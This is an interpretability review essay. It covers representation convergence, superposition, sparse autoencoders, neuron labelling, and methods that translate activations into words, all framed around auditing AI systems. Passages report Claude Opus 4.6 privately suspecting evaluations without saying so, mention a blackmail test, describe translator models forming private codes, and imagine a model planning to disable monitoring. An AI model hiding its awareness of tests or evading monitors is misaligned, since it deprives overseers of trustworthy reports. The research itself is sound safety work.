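If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks trained separately should come to resemble one another. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

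Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They gave the images to a vision network and the captions to a language model. For each item, they found the ten other items with the most similar activations in each network, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with one pair of networks and found an overlap of 13.5%, compared with about 1% by chance.

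Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some scores of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the score for unrelated data, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

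They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common score, linear CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. After the correction, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

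Later work disputes the claim about the overall arrangement. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. More capable networks agreed more about which items the tree links, even after the correction, but the trend flattened as the researchers also required the links' lengths to match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test.

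Shi and colleagues also found that the correction can remove a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still an open question whether networks converge on an overall arrangement. Networks with different distances between items could still have the same concepts. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, two networks with different training objectives can learn the same relation among items and the same ranking of which pairs are closer, but different distances.

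In a collection of only 1,024 items, two networks may choose the same neighbours because nothing more similar is available, so their agreement may not extend to fine detail. Koepke and colleagues therefore searched much larger collections. With 15 million items, the overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still far above chance but means that the networks mostly chose different neighbours. For a picture of a car, a vision network may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. However, the overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, and pairs of networks that handled the same kind of data continued to agree. The gain in agreement from more capable language models levelled off among recent ones.

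Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the test becoming finer as the collection grows. This fits Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. An auditor would learn from broad agreement that a state concerns cars, but perhaps not what the state represents about them.

Some similarity may also have nothing to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. CKA scores can be high for unrelated networks, so the exact numbers deserve caution, but the results are a good reason not to treat similarity as proof of shared understanding.

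*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "overwhelming" but reports no consensus on what they are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis has no adequate criterion for what determines a representation's content. Two networks' representations could match perfectly without showing whether either network represents "face" or "face or outlet".

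These results don't show whether Wentworth or Yudkowsky is right, because images and captions mostly concern ordinary objects and scenes, where Yudkowsky also expects some overlap. The networks also learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, so they may have picked up human categories from the data. A stronger test would use a system that learned without human examples.

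### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. This is good evidence that different learners can arrive at the same concepts, at least when they play the same game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that human players lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuations it preferred with ones it rejected, and searched for directions in its activations that distinguished the two. They then applied two filters:

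1. **Can another player learn it?** For each candidate concept, they collected positions that illustrated it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves there. They trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

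Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave the grandmasters no names or explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
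| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The purpose of this detour becomes clear only several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That is normally a bad trade, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White gains the advantage in a position that would be losing without the detour.

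The gain is encouraging but could have other causes. There were only four players, and all of them had seen AlphaZero's solutions before the second test, so there was no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this last explanation is less likely for players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

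The players also seem to have learned something that nobody could fully put into words. Schut and colleagues roughly described the concept behind the bishop puzzle as exploiting weaknesses while improving the position of the pieces, but they admitted that it was not clear exactly what the puzzles for that concept had in common. People may therefore partly grasp a concept, learning to recognise new cases long before they can define it, and recognition might be enough for some audits.

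The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected teachable ones. The rejected candidates may have been useless or too specific to a single position, so they aren't evidence of knowledge that humans can't grasp. But if AlphaZero had a concept that its earlier version couldn't learn from examples, the first filter would have removed it before any grandmaster saw it.

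## What do the neurons and features of trained networks show?

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people could learn. A broader test is to examine each part of a network and count how many a person can understand. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, that would strongly support the determinate-meaning position, and an auditor could work from a list of labels. If most neurons responded to nothing in particular, the agnostic could cite real networks as well as Rule 110.

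### Neurons that nobody could read

In 2023 the results favoured the agnostic. Nick Cammarata recalls two of them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In a project he had started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and scored a sample of them on a rubric that went up to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

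Many of these neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in Anthropic's model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a well-known example from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In the middle layers of other language models, researchers found neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single property of the surrounding text. In the early layers, they had to combine several neurons to recover most properties, which suggested that the meaning might be in the combinations.

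### How two neurons can store five concepts

A feature is a candidate unit of meaning, usually a direction in the space of activations. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

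With one concept per neuron, two neurons could store only two concepts. But the network can store five by giving each concept its own combination of values across the two neurons, so that the concepts point in evenly spaced directions, like the tips of a star. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the concept's value for that neuron and adds the two results.

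| Concept | Value in neuron A | Value in neuron B | Reading when only an apple is present | Reading when a dog and a heart are present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Boat | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Eye | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Heart | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A later layer that ignores readings up to 0.31 gets the right answer when only an apple is present. But when a dog and a heart appear together, their values for neuron B cancel out, and the only reading above 0.31 is for an apple, although no apple is present. So this kind of storage works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. Neuron A responds to apples, dogs and hearts, so anyone who studied it by itself would call it polysemantic.

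Anthropic researchers found evidence that networks can learn to represent more features than they have neurons. They trained a small network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, the network used one neuron for each of 30 features and did not represent the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network began to overlap them in regular shapes, including triangles and pentagons.

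Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is only one possible cause. Another is that the observer lacks the concept the neuron represents. In an example from a discussion of the essay, a neuron becomes more active when a gas gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Its single meaning is entropy, which increases in both cases, but it looks polysemantic to anyone who has never heard of entropy.

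### Unmixing the features

If superposition is right, an interpreter has to find the directions before reading anything. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a long list of features. In a common version, it takes a list of activations x and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f holds the strength of each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

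‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the second penalty.

The two-neuron example shows why the penalty is necessary. When only an apple is present, A is 1 and B is 0. An autoencoder that already had the five directions could rebuild this perfectly as "apple" with a strength of 1, or as "dog" and "heart" with strengths of 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the apple and 3.24λ for the pair, so the autoencoder uses the apple. But when a dog and a heart are present, the autoencoder wrongly uses "apple" at 0.62, because that has a smaller penalty than two features at 1. The network's later layer would make the same mistake, so the autoencoder would correctly describe how the network interprets the picture, even though that interpretation is wrong.

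Anthropic's researchers applied autoencoders with between about 2,000 and 100,000 features to their 512-neuron model. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. One feature was active on uses of the word "God" and made the model more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid" or "-zilla". The neuron that contributed most to this feature seemed, by itself, to respond mainly to non-English text. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as finding a bigger AI inside the small one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders could also split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an image network, into cleaner parts.

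This was the best evidence yet for the determinate-meaning position, because a better method had found meanings in neurons that had looked meaningless. If the method really had found them, the agnostics had mistaken a limit of their tools for a fact about the network.

But the reconstructions were much less faithful than their scores suggested. Suppose a language model has a loss, or average surprise, of 2. Removing a layer's activations raises the loss to 13, while replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 3. Researchers could report that the autoencoder recovers 10/11, or 91%, of the loss, even though a language model with a loss of 3 is much worse than one with a loss of 2. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth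 of the compute. The features had therefore left out information that mattered a lot to GPT-4's predictions.

### Random networks and repeated runs

An interpretable feature might also come from the autoencoder and the text rather than from anything the network has learned. To test this, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. An automated system then wrote descriptions of the features and tested how well they predicted the features' activity. By this measure, the features of random transformers were about as interpretable as those of trained ones.

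A random network still passes on information about its input, so the word "Tuesday" produces different activations from the word "Wednesday". An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "Tuesday" even if the network has learned nothing about days. Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted alignment maps matched untrained models for a similar reason. Being able to read a concept from a network's activations is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the network has that concept.

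Interventions are better evidence. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model began mentioning the bridge in answer to almost anything. The feature clearly affected behaviour as expected from its label. But researchers have tested very few of the millions of listed features so vividly.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, changing only the random starting values. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Anthropic's earlier comparison on its small model was more encouraging, with a median correlation of 0.72 between a feature and its closest match in another run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

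That seems right, and it weakens the claim that the meanings are determinate more than the claim that they exist. Two bad thermometers can give different readings in a room that has a definite temperature. But an auditor who finds a feature for deception in one run and not in another needs further reason to trust either run's list of features.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks that produce the same image but were made in different ways. Each network takes the position of a point in an image and outputs its colour, so a neuron's activations across all the points also form a picture that researchers can look at. The researchers took networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and for each one trained another network by the standard method to produce the same image. In the evolved network for an image of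 a skull, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures were broken and jumbled, and changing a weight usually distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation.

So two networks can produce the same picture even if only one of them has parts that correspond to the parts of the picture. This supports the agnostic's claim that we can't infer such parts from good performance. However, the trained networks only had to reproduce one image, so their training didn't reward learning that mouths open. Training on millions of images of faces favors treating a mouth as a unit much more strongly. We don't yet know whether standard training on varied data removes the fractures or only hides them on familiar inputs.

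### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that the field had slipped from a modest claim to a much more ambitious one. The modest claim, which Smith thinks is well supported, is that networks represent some things as directions in the space of activations. The ambitious claim, the strong feature hypothesis, is that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation. If so, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network, and researchers could make it safe by checking every entry. At the time, Anthropic's researchers had an autoencoder with 34 million features and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more to find.

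One of Smith's objections is that a longer list of features is not necessarily better. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features describe it correctly, but an autoencoder with room for more may learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". At the extreme, it could learn one feature for every example it has seen, which would describe the examples perfectly but explain nothing. Anthropic's researchers saw features split in this way. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one for "the" in mathematical text, while the one with 16,384 had separate features for "the" in machine learning, in complex analysis, and in topology and algebra.

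Smith also doubts that every variable inside a network is about something in the text. Programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, no collection of sentences would reveal its meaning, which depends on the procedure the counter belongs to. Researchers who judge each feature by the sentences that activate it would probably mark the counter as uninterpretable.

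The most important objection for this dispute comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, and tacitly if the system as a whole behaves accordingly though no part stands for it. Dennett argued that a system can't rely on explicit representations alone. If a network consults a statement of how knights move, something must still apply that statement, and applying it can't always require consulting another statement.

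AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search found that the move leads to better positions. The program does then have this preference, but it may have no internal state that represents the reason. Bacteria likewise behave as if they were trying to leave many descendants, without representing that goal anywhere. If an AI system's goals were tacit in this sense, a complete list of its features would not include them.

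There may also be no single list of features to complete. A model could, for example, represent a thousand animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, where each dimension is an attribute such as size or furriness and "elephant" is a combination of these attributes. Animals are the natural units for the parts of the model that look up facts about elephants, but furriness is the natural unit for the parts that work out whether someone with allergies is at risk. A diagram in terms of animals makes the look-ups simple but gives the allergy mechanism a thousand small connections, while a diagram in terms of attributes simplifies the allergy mechanism and complicates the look-ups. Combining the two sets of features doesn't help, because each set already accounts for all of the activations by itself.

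This hypothetical example suggests a claim that is easier to defend. A state could have a definite meaning *for a given part of the network*, even if it has no definite meaning for the network as a whole.

Looking for features may still be useful. According to Smith, a partial list of features can be enough to find particular examples of worrying behaviour, but not to guarantee that there are none. Smith later wrote that the argument should have been made more confidently and that far fewer researchers still held the ambitious view. In December 2025, Smith, Neel Nanda and others on the same team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical use.

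### Rereading the cat and car neuron

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had gone wrong earlier than this, when they concluded that neurons mix unrelated features. He had helped persuade them in 2020, when he and Chris Olah published a circuit from InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. The circuit became a standard illustration of superposition.

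The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), in *推翻一切！* (2026), describes how Cammarata reread the evidence. Researchers used to study a neuron by having a program generate the image that activated it most strongly. Because InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the generated images activate the network more like real photographs do. They also looked at what made each neuron's activation strongly negative.

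With these methods, the neuron for cats and cars turned out to detect V shapes. Its activation was positive for the pointed faces of foxes, flames, and the spreading jets of a fireboat, and negative for round things such as balls and wheels. The supposed dog neurons detected symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars or dogs. Cammarata adds that if the network encoded the car in that particular combination of neurons, something later in the network should recover it, but nothing does.

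"V shape" is a better reading of the cat and car neuron than "cat or car" for the reason Geiger and colleagues give. It predicts the neuron's response to a fireboat, which the older reading doesn't. This is what a defender of determinate meaning would hope to find. It is also a reason for caution, because the older reading came from leading researchers and lasted for years.

Cammarata then asked why almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was interpretable. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were interpretable. He concludes that the original design had overloaded its last layers, and that superposition was the wrong explanation.

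He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, the neurons covered broader categories, so a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. In a more extreme test, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to Leiphone, all ten were readable. One of them, for curves and rings, had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

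This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, but the squeezed layer isn't a very fair test of superposition. Anthropic's small network overlapped its features only when they were rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph. Superposition should be more likely in a language model, which has to store information about many people and places that seldom appear in its training text. Findings about InceptionV1 also conflict. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that autoencoders made some of its neurons cleaner, while Cammarata reportedly found that the autoencoders' features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

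The retrained network also provides some support for the agnostic view. The two versions had the same size and the same data, but only one had a readable last layer. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new design will resemble the readable one.

### One main job per neuron

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called them its two poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

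This 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things. The OpenAI project scored how well a description predicted a neuron's activations, and it used much weaker tools on a much weaker model. In the new audit, the test was whether a neuron's activations have a common theme. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and says that the share depends on where one sets the cutoff, especially on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

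He attributes most of the neurons that still look polysemantic to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained network would think the neuron detected unrelated things.

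The idea is attractive, but it risks the same problem as Putnam's rock, because almost any two things are connected by some chain of associations. Leiphone reports another of his examples, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. If a chain like that counts as an explanation, it is hard to think of a neuron that couldn't be explained. The claim is much stronger when researchers have watched the links appear in order during training, as Cammarata says he has. A good control would be to mix up the responses of different neurons and see how often a judge still finds a plausible chain.

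Even a real history doesn't fully determine what the neuron means now. If "diy" and "do it yourself" lead the network to do the same thing, it makes sense to treat them as having one meaning. Flowers and broccoli presumably need different continuations, so some other part of the network has to tell them apart.

### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's essay is informal, but a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model's neurons are divided into many groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of these neurons' activations at each step and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have one role,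 or one that matters far more than the others. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description alone, repaired 73% of the repairable damage that came from removing the neuron.
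- The agents wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation and the new text are the most impressive because both test the description by using it. The 95% accuracy is less impressive, because most alarms can still be false when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is 95% accurate both when it fires and when it doesn't, then in a thousand passages the judge will usually catch the real case but also raise about 50 false alarms. That would be a serious problem if the neuron were a sign of deception.

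A write-up by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asks whether the sparsity holds in other models. It covers 23 open models and measures how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In every family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

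| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every label were clear, a person reading one per second would need more than three days without sleep to read the labels of the neurons behind a single token in the largest Gemma model. An auditor might need fewer labels, since many of those neurons may have little to do with the auditor's question. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to what the model does.

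In the model that Goodfire tested, the share of active neurons kept also depends on whether one counts the expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Their rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons if that expert is excluded and about 18% if it is included.

Superposition may still occur in the residual stream, which the blocks of neurons in these language models read from and add their results to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that compression is needed more in the stream, and that overlapping features everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers could also be right to look for overlapping directions in the stream.

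### What a label leaves out

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several replies to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no major change in the prospects for interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

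Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly true, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining a computation. Someone who knew what every variable in a hand-written chess program meant would still not know why the program gave up its queen, unless they also knew how the variables combine, over many steps, to favour that move.

Smith makes the same point about a feature for Arabic. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with its Arabic feature explains very little. The feature might respond to the letters of the alphabet or to the grammar, which would be quite different abilities. Tigges and colleagues go some way beyond labels by examining each neuron's inputs and what its output does. But describing one neuron's inputs and effects falls far short of explaining how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce an answer. Cammarata says that what he reports is not a full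 solution, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The original aim of interpretability was closer to Hilton's standard. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour, including in situations that a model never met in training. Labels built from ordinary text are least reliable in those situations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mostly about Colorado but occasionally about tornadoes. An interpreter who had seen only the common cases would label it "Colorado" and be right nearly every time. If the rare case were a plan to disable the monitoring instead of a tornado, that label would be worse than having no label at all.

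## Can a network's activity be translated into words, and can the translation be trusted?

A label such as "Colorado" describes a neuron across all inputs, while a translation would describe what a network represented at one moment on one input. A translation might therefore reveal a plan to disable the monitoring the first time the plan occurred. In 2026 Anthropic published a method for producing such translations, which it has used to audit Claude models before release.

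### Into text and back

The method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a list of feature strengths, and somebody must then work out what each feature stands for. An NLA rewrites it as English. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

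1. The *verbalizer* receives the activation for one token at one layer, in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes four or five short passages as a description.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and outputs a list of numbers, which is its guess at the original activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its guess closer to the original. It also makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to good guesses.

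The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the estimate of it, and h̄ is the average activation. A pair that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1.

This score does not require the text to be readable. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. Claude had read the same text as the model under study, without seeing any activations, and had been told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. For the rest of training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. The pairs scored about 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8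 at the end.

### What the translations got right and wrong

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Descriptions that were fluent but uninformative would have been very unlikely to lead them to those examples.

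The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They translated activations from 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any translation mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote down this suspicion. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the translations showed less suspicion than the model's own writing did. Even tokens right next to a written suspicion had translations that didn't mention it.

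Many of the descriptions' statements about the input text were false, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. Researchers can catch these errors by reading the passage, but they have no comparable way to check a statement that the model suspects it is being tested.

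### Why a good score doesn't make a description true

The philosopher Keith Donnellan pointed out that someone at a party can pick out a guest as "the man drinking a martini" even if his glass contains water. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar point about NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text may still be wrong about what the activation does.

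Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B to measure how much individual statements matter to the reconstruction. On a scale where 0% is the similarity between a reconstruction and the wrong activation and 100% is a perfect reconstruction, the NLA averaged 84%. Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the method often misses information that is known to be there. The score stayed high when the text was paraphrased but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist.

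A worse problem appeared in small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the exact right description. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words reliably carried information about the activation to the reconstructor. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make much less use of the false words, which revealed the codes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But a code in which "mirror" stands for something other than a mirror might still work after translation, so testing with a separately trained reconstructor seems better.

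### Training on questions with known answers

Other activation verbalizers (models that put activations into words) are trained on questions with known answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model, which they call an oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. One example, from Anthropic's description of the training, is "Does this text express a positive sentiment?" The oracle is also trained to predict the words just before or after the token that the activation came from. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles handle tasks unlike those in training, and match or beat other interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

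An auditor can ask an oracle about deception directly, whereas an NLA's description might never mention it. But the question is also a hint, and an oracle can give a plausible answer without getting it from the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when the researchers pressed for them. Many apparent successes could also be "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers the nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it. Answers are hardest to check on the questions that matter most, since nobody has a reliable list of moments when a model was planning to deceive.

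### Reading what a model is disposed to say

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens uses the network's own later layers, rather than a trained translator, to find the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

A small change to an activation passes through the remaining layers and changes the network's final state, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each number in the final state changes with each number in the activation. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts, so that it reflects what an activation generally does rather than its use in a single context. The lens is then

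J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

where h is the activation, norm rescales the result, and W is the table the network itself uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. Each token in the vocabulary thus has its own direction in the space of activations. The researchers call the states they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

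For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's list in that order. In roughly the first third of the layers, though, the list is mostly noise. This noise is reassuring because it shows that the method can fail visibly, while a trained translator may write fluent sentences whatever it is given.

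The lens covers only a small part of what the network holds. It is limited to concepts that fit in one token, and the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses "spider", the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along the "spider" direction and how much along "ant". They then swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. If the amounts were 3 and 0.5, for example, they would become 0.5 and 3. After the swap, the model answers 6 instead of 8.

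In another experiment, the researchers made the same swap of "China" for "France" on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap failed most often when the original concept had barely registered in the lens.

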